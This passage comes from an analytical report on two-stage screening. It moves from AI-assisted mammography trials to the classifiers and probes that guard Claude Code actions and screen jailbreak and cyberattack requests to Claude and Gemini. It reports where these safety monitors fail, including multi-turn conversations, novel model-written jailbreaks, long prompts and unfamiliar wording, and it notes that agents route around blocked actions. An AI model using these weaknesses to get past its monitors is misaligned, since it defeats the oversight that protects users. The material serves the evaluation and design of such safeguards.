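A model reviewer can help decide which outputs still need a human. In the running example, the screen flags 1,080 outputs, of which 90 are faulty. If the model checks them all and its errors are independent of the screen's, it flags 72 of the faulty outputs and about 50 of the sound ones. Humans with time for 120 reviews would find about ten faults by picking at random from the 1,080 outputs, and about 71 by picking from those the model flagged. The specific test in Bouttell and Hawkins's model has the same effect. The effect is weaker if the model reviewer and the screen make the same mistakes.

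Humans should review the outputs the model flags first, but the outputs it clears should stay in the queue. Of the roughly 958 outputs the model clears, 18 (1.9%) are faulty, which is above the 1% fault rate at which a $20 review by a perfect human is worth its cost. If humans have time for 540 reviews, they should check everything the model flagged and then about 420 of the outputs it cleared. They would find about 80 of the 90 faults, compared with 72 if they checked only the flagged outputs.

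## What happened when AI scores decided how many radiologists read a scan?

Breast screening also has too few expert reviewers, and some programmes now use an AI score to ration them. In most of Europe, two radiologists read every mammogram (breast X-ray). If they suspect cancer, they can discuss the scan at a consensus meeting, and the programme recalls the woman for more tests if the suspicion remains. Nearly all the scans they read are of healthy women. The AI score serves as the first-stage screen by identifying scans that need less attention, and the radiologists provide the expert review.

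### One reader or two

The best evidence comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women between April 2021 and December 2022. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes its two arms. In the standard arm, two radiologists read each scan. In the AI arm, software called Transpara first scored each scan from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, so the AI never cleared a scan by itself.

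The software came calibrated to put about a tenth of scans in each score group, so a cut-off of 10 should have sent roughly 10% of scans to a second reader. In the trial, 7.2% of scans scored 10.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results, including the interval cancers found up to two years after screening.

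| | AI arm | Standard arm |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Healthy women recalled | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The AI arm needed 44.2% fewer readings than the standard arm, almost the same reduction as in the interim results. Radiologists found one cancer per 181 readings in the AI arm, compared with one per 419 in the standard arm. Interval cancers were 12% less common in the AI arm, but the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers aimed to rule out an increase of 20% or more, and narrowly did.

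The rise in sensitivity is harder to interpret. Radiologists in the AI arm found 76 more cancers at screening, but the rates imply only about 11 fewer interval cancers (about 82, versus 93 in the standard arm). Random assignment should give both arms similar numbers of cancers, so apart from chance, most of the additional ones would probably have stayed hidden for at least two years. The next screening round would have found some of them, and others might never have caused harm. Finding more slow-growing cancers raises sensitivity even if radiologists miss just as many dangerous ones.

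The trial also showed signs of real benefit. Of the 76 additional cancers, 53 were invasive, and most of those were small and had not spread to the lymph nodes. The AI arm also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89). But the trial covered one country, one AI system and one type of mammography machine, with fairly experienced radiologists, as an expert notes in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves*.

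### Assigning readers and showing them marks

Besides changing the number of readers, MASAI let radiologists in the AI arm see each scan's score. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious areas. Radiologists were told to switch on these marks only after reading the scan without them. For roughly the top 1% of scores, they were told to recall the woman unless the finding was obviously false.

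The trial tested these changes together, so it cannot measure the effect of each one. But removing the second reader from more than nine in ten scans can hardly find more cancers by itself, so the 29% rise in the detection rate must come mainly from the scores, the marks and the recall instruction, apart from any contribution from chance. The saved work came from assigning fewer readers. Single readers may also have missed some cancers that a second reader would have seen, and the trial shows only that the gains from the other changes were larger than any such loss.

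Hernström and colleagues intended the scores to influence the radiologists. They expected radiologists to raise fewer false alarms on scans they knew were low-risk and to miss fewer cancers on scans they knew were high-risk. The influence had limits, since radiologists recalled only 38.9% of the women with the highest scores, despite the instruction.

Studies that kept the AI's results from the first readers found smaller gains. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish study, in which radiologists read without seeing the AI's results and a scan above a set score went to a consensus meeting even if no radiologist had flagged it. Hernström and colleagues report a 4 to 5% increase in detection in two prospective studies, one Swedish and one Hungarian, that added AI to a single reader. The software also differed, so the AI's marks may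 not explain the whole gap.

A team that uses a score to assign reviewers to AI outputs, but hides the score from the reviewers, should therefore not expect MASAI's gain in detection. To measure the effect of assignment alone, a trial would need a third arm in which the score sets the number of readers and nobody sees the score or the marks.

### Letting the AI clear scans

A bolder design lets the AI classify the scans it is most confident about. *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* (Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues, 2022) calls this decision referral. A scan that scores below a lower cut-off counts as normal, one that scores above an upper cut-off counts as suspicious, and a radiologist reads the rest. This applies the "believe the extreme" rule to one of the two readers.

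Researchers simulated the design on past scans from the German screening programme. For their main example, they chose a lower cut-off that gave the AI 97% sensitivity on validation data and an upper one that gave it 98% specificity. This was the best combination they found for raising a radiologist's sensitivity without lowering specificity. They then tested it on 2,793 cancers and 80,058 normal scans from two sites that had supplied no training data.

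| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Scans correctly cleared by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 87.2% | 93.4% | 0% |
| AI alone | 84.6% | 91.3% | 91.3% |
| Decision referral, main example | 89.8% | 94.3% | 63.0% |
| Decision referral, more cautious cut-offs | 93.3% | 91.0% | 44.5% |

The AI was less accurate overall than the average radiologist, but the two combined outperformed either alone. The AI was much more accurate at extreme scores than at middling ones, and the radiologist decided the cases with middling scores. It can therefore make sense to let a screen decide some cases without review, even if it is less accurate than the reviewer on average.

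Choosing between the settings in the last two rows requires comparing their costs. At the German rate of about six cancers per 1,000 women, the more cautious cut-offs catch one more cancer for roughly every 150 additional false alarms, and leave more scans to read. Leibig and colleagues offer a range of such settings but don't assign costs to them.

The simulation included only cancers that screening had found, so it left out any that both radiologists had missed. It also assumed that radiologists would accept every confident AI decision. Vara, the company that makes the software, funded the study and employed several of the researchers.

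### What German radiologists did with the design

Vara's system then went into routine use at 12 German screening sites in the PRAIM study. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) followed 461,818 women, 260,739 of whom had at least one radiologist who used the AI. The developers had used past data to choose cut-offs that would label about 60% of scans "normal" and 1.5% highly suspicious. If a radiologist judged a highly suspicious scan normal, a warning called the safety net prompted them to look again.

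Radiologists still read the scans labelled normal, so PRAIM did not remove any readings. The AI group had a detection rate of 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 in the control group, and a slightly lower recall rate. These figures are adjusted because radiologists chose for each scan whether to use the AI viewer, and some used it for the scans labelled normal and then switched to other software for the rest. The adjustment increased the AI group's lead in detection rate from 8% to 17.6%, with a confidence interval from 5.7% to 30.8%.

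In the study, the safety net warned radiologists 2,233 times about scans they had just judged normal. They changed their minds 1,077 times, and 204 of these women had cancer. That is about one cancer for every 11 warnings, although the other radiologist might have caught some of these cancers anyway. The outcomes of the warnings that radiologists rejected are not yet known.

Radiologists found 20 cancers among the 154,891 scans labelled normal, or one in about 7,700. At the average of 39 seconds per reading, two radiologists would spend a combined 168 hours or so on such scans for each cancer found. Radiologists also recalled 95 women for each cancer found in these scans, compared with about seven per cancer in the AI group as a whole.

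Eisemann and colleagues estimated what would have happened if nobody had read the scans labelled normal. Readings would have fallen by 56.7% and recalls by 15.0%, and cancer detection would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group. But the 20 cancers include only those that radiologists caught. Longer follow-up is needed to find cancers that both the AI and the radiologists missed.

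In March 2026, Esperanza Elías-Cabot and colleagues reported in *Nature Medicine* on a Spanish study of 31,301 women in which no radiologist read the scans that AI rated low-risk. The study used the same version of Transpara as MASAI and counted those scans as normal. Two radiologists with AI support read the others, so this study too combines assignment with assistance. According to Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, the workload fell by 63.6% and detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women. Recalls also rose, from 4.8% to 5.5%, or about seven more women recalled for each additional cancer detected.

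### Learning when the clinician is more reliable

Decision referral assumes that extreme scores are the reliable ones. CoDoC, a system from Google and its research partners, instead learns from data which scores to trust (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022, *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis*; final version in *Nature Medicine*, 2023). It leaves the diagnostic AI unchanged and needs only past cases with the AI's score, the clinicians' opinion and the true diagnosis.

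From these, it estimates how accurate the clinicians are at each score and compares them with the AI. The goal is to maximise

w × sensitivity + (1 − w) × specificity

where w is a weight between 0 and 1. For a score at which the AI would clear the case, this means deferring to the clinicians when

w × f₁ × Se > (1 − w) × f₀ × (1 − Sp)

Here f₁ and f₀ measure how common the score is among faulty and sound cases, and Se and Sp are the clinicians' sensitivity and specificity at that score. The left side is the value of the faults they would catch, and the right side is the harm from their false alarms.

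This is the same comparison as at the lower edge of the review band, but with a review fee of zero. The weight can also be set from costs, since w = pM / [pM + (1 − p)F] gives the same decisions as minimising the cost of errors. With a base rate of 1%, M = $2,000 and F = $100, w is about 0.17. Instead of using costs, Dvijotham and colleagues looked for settings that improved sensitivity without losing specificity, or the reverse. The formula ignores the clinicians' time, so it would defer a case for even a tiny gain in accuracy.

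Accuracy at each score is hard to estimate when faults are rare. The British data used to fit the deferral rule contained only 243 cancers, so many different cut-offs can perform equally well. CoDoC therefore smooths the estimates across neighbouring scores before comparing them.

The main test used past scans from 25,856 British women, 414 of whom had a cancer diagnosis within 39 months.

| Arrangement | Sensitivity | Specificity | Human readings per woman |
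|---|---|---|---|
| Double reading, with a third opinion if needed | 67.6% | 96.1% | At least 2 |
| AI alone | 64.9% | 93.9% | 0 |
| CoDoC, deferring to double reading | 68.3% | 96.9% | About 0.7 |
| CoDoC, deferring to one reader | 64.4% | 96.5% | 0.15 |

Deferring to double reading improved both measures and cut the readings by two-thirds. Dvijotham and colleagues report a 25% fall in false positives, although the rounded specificities give about 21%. They also call the last arrangement more accurate than double reading, but its sensitivity was 3.2 percentage points lower. Per 10,000 women, it would miss about five more cancers than double reading, raise about 39 fewer false alarms and save at least 18,500 readings. Leaving the false alarms aside, it is the better choice only if finding a cancer is worth less than roughly 3,600 readings.

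A rule for deferring to clinicians can help only if the AI's score indicates when the clinicians are right and the AI is wrong. In tuberculosis screening with chest X-rays, CoDoC reduced false positives by 5 to 15% for three of five commercial AI systems. For the other two, the researchers showed that no rule based on the confidence score could have significantly improved the results.

### How clearing cases changes a reader's measured accuracy

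After an AI removes some cases, a radiologist's accuracy on the rest can be misleading. *A theory of ROC analysis of rule-out and rule-in diagnostics* (Mastrianni, Fan and colleagues, 2026) works out how the reader's ROC curve changes when an AI rules cases out or in at a fixed cut-off.

The researchers applied the theory to 390 test images from Emory University in Atlanta. Radiologists alone had a sensitivity of 76.3% and a specificity of 76.8%. The researchers then assumed that an AI with 85% sensitivity and 50% specificity had cleared some of the images first, and kept the radiologists' recorded decisions on the rest. Combined sensitivity fell to 69.7%, and combined specificity rose to 88.2%.

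The radiologists' decisions did not change, but their measured sensitivity rose from 76.3% to 82% (69.7 divided by 85) on the images that the AI left for them. This happened because the AI cleared a disproportionate number of the cancers that they had missed, so those cancers no longer counted against them. A team that measures its reviewers only on flagged outputs can mistake the same effect for better reviewing and overlook a fall in the sensitivity of the whole system.

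The ROC curve also covers a narrower range of false-positive rates. If the AI clears half of the healthy cases, the combined false-positive rate cannot exceed 50%, even if the radiologist flags every remaining case. In a rule-in design, the combined rate cannot fall below the AI's own false-positive rate.

The earlier multiplication rule would have predicted a combined sensitivity of only 64.9% for the Emory images, because it assumes that the AI and the radiologists err independently. Their scores actually had a correlation of 0.40 on images with cancer and 0.09 on images without it. Mastrianni and colleagues prove for several common statistical models that, if each stage's own accuracy stays the same, a rule-out design works better when the correlation is higher among faulty cases and lower among sound ones. The AI then mostly clears cancers the radiologist would have missed anyway, and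 each stage can remove the other's false alarms.

This worked well in data from Stockholm, where the correlation was 0.67 for cancers and 0.07 for healthy women, and the AI was also more accurate than the radiologists. Clearing about half of the healthy women lowered sensitivity by at most 0.2 percentage points in each of four breast-density groups and raised specificity by 4 to 7 points.

A rule-in design reverses these effects. An AI that adds flags is most useful when it catches faults that the reviewer misses, so it is less valuable when the two agree on faulty cases. Decision referral uses both designs, so the same correlation can help one part and hurt the other. A developer therefore has to measure the correlation separately for faulty and sound outputs, even when both stages are AI models.

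In a third dataset, from the Netherlands, the AI was far more accurate than the median radiologist. Every combination beat that radiologist, but none beat the AI alone. A human review stage can make results worse when the screen is much better than the reviewer. All these projections assume that radiologists keep the same standard for flagging a scan. Mastrianni and colleagues consider this unlikely because radiologists adjust to how common cancer is.

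### Did anyone derive a cut-off from costs?

None of the four main studies did.

| Study | Role of the AI score | Basis of the cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| MASAI | Assigns one reader or two | About the top tenth of scans |
| Leibig and colleagues | Decides extreme cases, refers the rest | Sensitivity and specificity on validation data |
| PRAIM | Labels normal scans, triggers warnings | About 60% labelled normal and 1.5% highly suspicious |
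| CoDoC | Chooses between AI and clinicians | Better sensitivity at equal specificity, or the reverse |

We can still estimate which costs would justify MASAI's cut-off. If we ignore false alarms, a second reading is worthwhile when π × g × M exceeds r, where g is the share of faults that only the second reader would catch. Double reading in the trial found 5.0 cancers per 1,000 women. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, a Norwegian study, reports that 87.1% of the cancers found at screening scored 10 on the same software version. Leibig's German data suggest that one radiologist finds about 87% of the cancers that two would find.

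With these figures, a second reading finds one more cancer per 130 scans that score 10, and one per 11,000 scans that score lower. Low-scoring cancers are probably harder to see, and if a single reader misses half of them, a second reading finds one more per 2,900 or so low-scoring scans. MASAI's cut-off is therefore reasonable for any programme willing to do more than 130 extra readings, but fewer than 2,900, to find one more cancer. The range is wide because the score separates the two groups well. These figures are averages, and a second reading of scans that score 9 would probably find more cancers than the average for the lower group.

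A cut-off based on volume or on a fixed score also needs checking after every software update. In the Norwegian study, the share of screen-detected cancers that scored 10 rose from 87.1% to 93.5% with a newer version, while the share of interval cancers that scored 10 stayed at about 45%.

Hill and Roadevin (2026), in *Economic evaluation of artificial intelligence for cancer detection*, modelled the British screening programme with data from a large prospective trial. Replacing one of the two readers with AI saved £31 over the lifetime of each woman invited, and using AI alone saved £160. Replacing only one reader gave each woman about 0.0001 more years of healthy life than using AI alone. Keeping a human reader would therefore be worth the money only if a year of healthy life were worth about £1.3 million, compared with the £20,000 they used. To find the best cut-off for sharing the work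 between AI and radiologists, a programme would have to make the same comparison at each possible score.

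## How do AI developers' own two-stage checks perform?

The radiology programmes set their cut-offs by volume or by accuracy on past scans, and AI developers mostly do the same. Detailed figures are available for three of their two-stage checks. Anthropic uses one to vet the actions of Claude Code. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes another, which stops Anthropic's models from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Kramár and colleagues tested the third, which looks for requests to Gemini for help with cyberattacks.

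| | Claude Code | Constitutional Classifiers++ | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen | Language model giving a yes or no | Small language model, later a probe | Probe |
| Reviewer | Same model, reasoning step by step | Larger language model | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| Basis of the screen's cut-off | Instruction to err toward blocking | Flags nearly all known attacks | Lowest weighted error on validation data |
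| Share sent to review | About 8.5% | About 10%, later 5.5% | About 8% |

### What the second look does in Claude Code

Claude Code's classifier doesn't screen every action. An agent can read and search files, and edit files inside the project folder, without a check, because reading changes nothing and users can review the edits through version control. The classifier examines the rest, including shell commands and web requests. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* gives a second-hand account of a stress test on 128 ambiguous scenarios, in which the check missed 81% of the risky actions, many of them file edits that skipped the classifier.

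For the actions that the classifier does see, Anthropic reports these error rates:

| | Harmless actions flagged | Real dangerous actions missed | Synthetic data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |
| Number of test cases | 10,000 | 52 | 1,000 |

The filter flags 93.4% of the real dangerous actions and the two stages together block 83%, so the second stage blocks 83/93.4, or about 89%, of the dangerous actions that reach it. The filter also flags 8.5% of harmless actions and the two stages together block 0.4%, so the second stage blocks 0.4/8.5, or about 5%, of the harmless actions that reach it. A flag from the filter therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 11 and a flag from the second stage about 19, which together multiply the odds that an action is dangerous by just over 200.

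Suppose one action in 1,000 is dangerous (Anthropic does not publish the real share). Among 100,000 actions, the filter would flag 93 of the 100 dangerous ones and about 8,490 harmless ones, so only 1.1% of its flags would be correct. After the second stage, 83 dangerous and 400 harmless actions would remain flagged, so 17% of the flags would be correct.

Five out of six blocks would still be false alarms, but a false alarm usually leads only to a retry. Claude Code gives the agent the reason for the block, and the agent usually finds another way to do the task. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code stops and prompts the user.

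The second stage may not be worth having, because false alarms are so cheap. In this example it prevents about 8,090 false alarms but releases about ten dangerous actions that the filter had caught. Even if the second stage costs nothing to run, it is worthwhile only when a missed dangerous action costs less than about 780 false alarms. If a false alarm costs ten cents for a retry, that limit is $78, much less than the damage from deleting a production database.

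The second stage looks better if dangerous actions are rarer. If one action in 100,000 is dangerous, the limit rises to about $7,800. False alarms also do more harm as they accumulate, because the 20th block in a session interrupts the user, and frequent interruptions would defeat the purpose of the check. With the filter alone, the 20th block would come after about 235 harmless actions, compared with about 5,000 with both stages.

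The estimate of 780 is also very uncertain because it depends on only 52 dangerous actions. A miss rate of 17% means nine misses, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 30%. The difference between the filter and the full check is only about five actions. Anthropic also tuned the filter on this set, so the filter's 6.6% miss rate is probably too low.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as authorised by the user. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up a proposed code change has not authorised it to overwrite the change's history. Anthropic tried to correct this by rewording the classifier's instructions, but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

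The classifier's errors also depend on its input. It receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, which might lead it to approve something dangerous. When Anthropic included the explanations and the results of earlier actions, performance on the dangerous actions fell. When Anthropic provided only the actions, the classifier missed the fewest dangerous ones but blocked things that users had plainly requested.

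Anthropic has since given the classifier more information, such as whether a code repository is public. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that the classifier's miss rate on synthetic attacks from the safety organisation Apollo Research had fallen from 12% to 7%. On attacks that Anthropic had not seen, the new version caught about half of the ones the old version missed, but missed about 2% of the ones it caught. Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses, so the 7% can't be compared with the earlier 17%. In a separate test, the check blocked 89% of planted dangerous commands, far more than human approvers did.

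The same announcement notes that about 10% of sessions at one customer, Gusto, include a block, and treats this as evidence that the check is useful. This is weak evidence, because with a false-positive rate of 0.4%, a session of 26 harmless actions has about a 10% chance of at least one block.

### Where the money goes in Constitutional Classifiers++

Anthropic built its Constitutional Classifiers to stop jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. The previous generation used one classifier for the user's prompt and another for the model's answer. Cunningham and colleagues replaced them with a single classifier that reads the two together. Testers found fewer ways past it, but it cost 50% more to run. The team then switched to newer models and put a smaller classifier in front of the main one.

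The developers set the larger classifier's cut-off so that, used alone, it would flag 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chats. They set the smaller one's cut-off to flag the vast majority of attacks from their earlier tests. As is usual in medical screening, a sensitive screen is followed by a specific review.

The smaller classifier costs about a third as much as the larger one and escalates about 10% of traffic. If one run of the larger classifier costs 1, the earlier formula s + qr gives an average cost per exchange of

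1/3 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.433

The screen contributes 0.333 to this total, or 77% of it, which matches the share Cunningham and colleagues report. The reviewer costs three times as much per case, but the screen costs more in total because it runs on every case.

By this calculation, the cascade should cost 2.3 times less than running the larger classifier on all traffic. The reported cost is 5.4 times lower than that of the previous single classifier, but the newer second-stage model alone accounts for a threefold reduction, which leaves a factor of about 1.8 for the cascade.

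By the same formula, escalating 5% of traffic instead of 10% would reduce the total cost by less than 12%, while a free screen would reduce it by 77%. Cunningham and colleagues came close to a free screen by using a linear probe, which reuses activations that the guarded model has already computed. In an example based on Google's open Gemma models, a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token (a word or part of a word), compared with about 8 billion for a small separate model.

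The probe escalates about 5.5% of traffic. Because the probe itself uses almost no compute, average compute falls to about 0.055, an eighth of the earlier cascade's and about a fortieth of the single classifier's.

The team tested this version on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, where it flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal. Out of 100,000 queries, the probe would escalate about 5,500 to the second stage, which would refuse about 50 and clear about 99% of those it receives. The final score combines both stages, with a weight of 55% on the probe and 45% on the larger classifier.

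| System | Relative cost | Serious vulnerabilities found by testers | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.073% |
| Single classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The savings are large enough to be convincing, but the evidence on detection is weaker. A serious vulnerability is a method that gets substantial answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. The final system had the lowest rate, about five per million test queries, compared with 19 for the oldest system. But that rate is based on a single discovery, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from almost zero to 28 per million. The team also changed the test questions and the rewards for testers along the way. Expert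 testers outside the reward programme found, with substantial effort, methods that worked on all the questions against the third system.

These tests measure how hard it is to find a successful method, so they do not give the sensitivity we need for the cost formulas. The closest figure is that roughly 1.4% of about 7,000 recorded attempts succeeded against a probe used alone.

We can still check whether the refusal rate is reasonable. Suppose that one query in 100,000 is a real attempt to get help with such a weapon and that the system catches nearly all of them. It refuses 500 of every million queries, and ten of those are real attempts. Ignoring running costs, the system is worth using if stopping one attempt is worth more than 49 unnecessary refusals, which is clearly true for weapons that could kill thousands of people. The same reasoning suggests that Anthropic could justify refusing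 many more queries if doing so caught even a few more attempts.

### How much should Gemini's probe defer?

The Gemini system uses both cut-offs, with a language model deciding the requests in between.

To choose the cut-offs, Kramár and colleagues imagine sending every request to the language model, then handing requests back to the probe from both ends of the score range. The probe passes those with the lowest scores and flags those with the highest. Each request handed back saves one call to the language model and changes the expected error. By always taking the step that adds the least error per call saved, they find the lowest error achievable for any number of calls. The error added by the last step is the capacity price λ, measured in errors instead of dollars.

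The first steps reduce the error because the probe judges some of the requests with extreme scores better than the language model does. Once those requests are back with the probe, further steps increase the error. The system therefore has the lowest error when it defers only some requests, about 8% in the main result. Deferring more makes it less accurate, even if the calls are free, because the language model starts to overturn the probe's correct decisions.

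Kramár and colleagues report that the pair can beat the language model alone at about one-fiftieth of its cost. But deferring 8% of requests would cost about one-twelfth as much as sending them all to the language model, if the deferred requests were of average length. The one-fiftieth figure may describe a cheaper point on the curve, or the deferred requests may be shorter than average. An appendix also gives the share deferred at the best point as about 3%, not 8%.

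The best point is uncertain for other reasons too. The team trained each type of probe from 100 random starting points and kept the one that did best on validation data. Repeating this process could produce a probe with noticeably different accuracy. Most points on the curve have overlapping error bars, and the team used the test data to find the minimum. It is safer to conclude that a little deferral achieves about as much as full review than to adopt the 8% figure.

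A more expensive reviewer did not help. Gemini 2.5 Pro alone had a weighted error of 2.21%, versus 2.04% for the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash. The cascade with Flash also did better than the one with Pro at every level of spending. Google has since released newer models, but a team still needs to compare reviewers on its own cases before paying more for one.

### What a weighting of 50 to 5 implies

Of the three systems, Gemini's comes closest to setting a cut-off from costs. Kramár and colleagues minimise a weighted average of error rates, with a weight of 50 for false alarms on ordinary requests and 5 for missed attacks. Because the weights apply to rates, and harmless requests far outnumber attacks, one false alarm counts for much less than ten times one miss.

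To find the implied costs, we compare the weights with the expected cost of errors per request:

(1 − p) × F × false-positive rate + p × M × miss rate

The two expressions lead to the same decisions if (1 − p)F is ten times pM. Rearranging gives

M/F = (5/50) × (1 − p)/p

If one request in 10,000 is an attack, M/F is 0.1 × 9,999, so the weighting counts a miss as about 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm. The ratio is about 100 if one request in 1,000 is an attack, and about 10,000 if one in 100,000 is. Kramár and colleagues say that attacks are very rare but don't give a base rate, so we can't tell what ratio their weighting implies.

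This weighting puts the best cut-off where the ROC curve's slope is 10, whatever the base rate. If attacks become ten times as common and the costs stay the same, the slope at the cut-off should fall to about 1, but a team that keeps the same weights will keep the same cut-off.

The team first used a weight of 1 for misses, which at a base rate of one in 10,000 implies that a miss is 200 times as bad as a false alarm. They raised it to 5 after seeing that the miss rates were extremely high. For their main probe, the change had this effect on short requests:

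| Weight on misses | Implied cost of a miss, in false alarms | Attacks missed | Ordinary requests wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 16.7% | 0.21% |
| 5 | 1,000 | 8.6% | 0.7% |

In a million requests that include 100 attacks, the higher weight catches about eight more attacks and adds about 4,900 false alarms, or roughly 600 for each additional attack caught. The change is worthwhile only if a miss is more than about 600 times as bad as a false alarm. Asking people whether they would accept 600 false alarms to catch one more attack is probably a better way to get their opinion than asking them to choose between weights of 1 and 5.

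A third weight, of 2, applies to false alarms on harmless security questions, such as a request to explain a past data breach. How bad each of these false alarms is depends on how common such questions are, as well as on the weight. If they make up 1% of harmless requests, the weights imply that each false alarm on one is about four times as bad as a false alarm on an ordinary request. If they make up 10%, the weights imply that it is about a third as bad.

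### Why one miss rate is not enough

The miss rates in the last table apply only to short requests. Kramár and colleagues also tested longer and more deceptive ones, and the results varied widely:

| Type of attack | Missed by the main probe | Missed by Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Short requests | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Requests in very long prompts | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Conversations over several turns | 26.3% | 13.5% |
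| Known jailbreaks | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| New jailbreaks written by a model | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The overall miss rate depends on which attacks people attempt. The probe would be the better detector if all attacks were known jailbreaks, but it would miss twice as many new ones as the language model would.

A screen can also fail badly on cases unlike its training data. The team trained its probes mostly on short prompts because training on long ones cost 22 times as much. A standard type of probe missed 10% of attacks in short prompts and 88% in long ones. The main probe avoids this problem by scoring small stretches of text and using the highest score, so a long harmless passage cannot dilute a short harmful one. The two probes performed almost equally well on short prompts, so testing only on those would have missed the difference.

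The false-alarm rate also varies with the type of request. The main probe flagged 0.7% of ordinary short requests, 6.7% of harmless security questions and 11.5% of harmless conversations about security. A company whose customers are mostly security professionals would have a much higher false-alarm rate than the headline figure, so it should choose its cut-offs using its own traffic.

### When both stages make the same mistakes

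A reviewer adds little if it repeats the screen's false alarms. Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Security*, show this with an example from the automated testing of AI models, where a scorer judges whether each simulated attack succeeded. If a simple scorer flags 90% of the successful attacks and 30% of the failed ones, its likelihood ratio is 3. If 5% of attacks succeed, only 14% of its flags are correct.

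A second judge then examines the flagged attacks. It would flag 85% of successes and 10% of failures, a likelihood ratio of 8.5. If the two judges err independently, as Böttcher and Felder assume for sequences of medical tests, the combined ratio is 3 × 8.5 = 25.5, and the predictive value rises to 57%.

If the judge always agrees with the scorer, its likelihood ratio is 1 and the predictive value stays at 14%. Partial copying also removes most of the benefit. If the judge copies the scorer on half of the flagged cases and decides the rest independently, it keeps 55% of the false alarms instead of 10%, and the predictive value reaches only 21%. These figures are calculated from assumed error rates, so they show how much dependence could matter but don't measure how much there is in practice.

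Noumi and colleagues recommend that the second stage use a model from a different provider, a different kind of evidence, or a fixed rule. They dismiss two prompts to the same model as "one detector with extra latency". Claude Code uses such a pair, yet its second stage removes 95% of the false alarms it receives. Asking a model to reason can evidently change its answers enough to be useful.

The Claude Code figures include the effect of any dependence between the stages, because Anthropic measured the second stage on cases that the first had flagged. A team needs to assume independence only if it tests each stage separately and then predicts their combined performance, instead of testing the whole pipeline.

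This design misses fewer faults overall when both stages miss the same ones, though shared false alarms bring no such benefit. If each stage misses 10% of faults, the pipeline misses 19% when the misses are independent, but only 10% when they overlap completely. Shared misses helped in the same way when AI and radiologists overlooked the same cancers.

Agreement about faults is less useful when a system averages the two stages' scores, as the final version of Constitutional Classifiers++ does. A high score from one stage can then make up for a middling score from the other, so it helps if the stages detect different attacks. On the recorded jailbreak attempts, Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe's scores were less correlated with those of a separate classifier than two separate classifiers' scores were with each other. Averaging the probe with one classifier also stopped more attacks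 than averaging the two classifiers, and it uses less compute. The team chose the weights for the average using the test data, but equal weights worked nearly as well.

This supports the advice to use different kinds of evidence. All the detectors were trained on similar data, but the probe uses the guarded model's activations and the classifiers use the text. Averaging still cannot help with an attack that the probe scores too low to escalate.

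*Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (Majhi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) shows how serious that limit can be. They compared classifiers that count words and phrases with a small neural network that costs more to run. On familiar kinds of jailbreak, one of these classifiers and the network shared only 23% of their errors, which suggested that a cascade would work well.

They then tested a cascade on 3,196 attacks from five sources that were not used to train the first-stage classifier. This classifier labelled 2,307 of them (72%) harmless, mostly with high confidence because the wording was unfamiliar. The cascade passed only uncertain cases to the network, about a fifth of the test set, so the network caught just 397 of the attacks that the classifier had missed. Overall, the cascade caught roughly 40% of the attacks, compared with 97.5% for the network alone. Tripling the width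 of the uncertain range had raised the cascade's share only from about 32% to that 40%.

The network may have trained on some of these sources, so its result could be too favourable. The screen failed either way, and the overlap measured on familiar attacks did not predict that failure.

Majhi and colleagues estimate that checking every request with the network costs $6.80 per million requests, while the cascade costs $3.58. If one request in 10,000 is an attack of the unfamiliar kind, the cascade saves $3.22 per million requests but misses about 57 more attacks. It saves about six cents for each additional missed attack, so at these prices it is better to send every request straight to the network.

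## What if reviewers miss faults, or disagree about them?

The threshold formulas use a fixed value for the reviewer's sensitivity. In practice, sensitivity depends partly on which outputs the screen sends for review, because people miss a larger share of faults when faults are rare. Moving the screen's cut-off therefore also changes the reviewer's sensitivity.

### People miss what they seldom find

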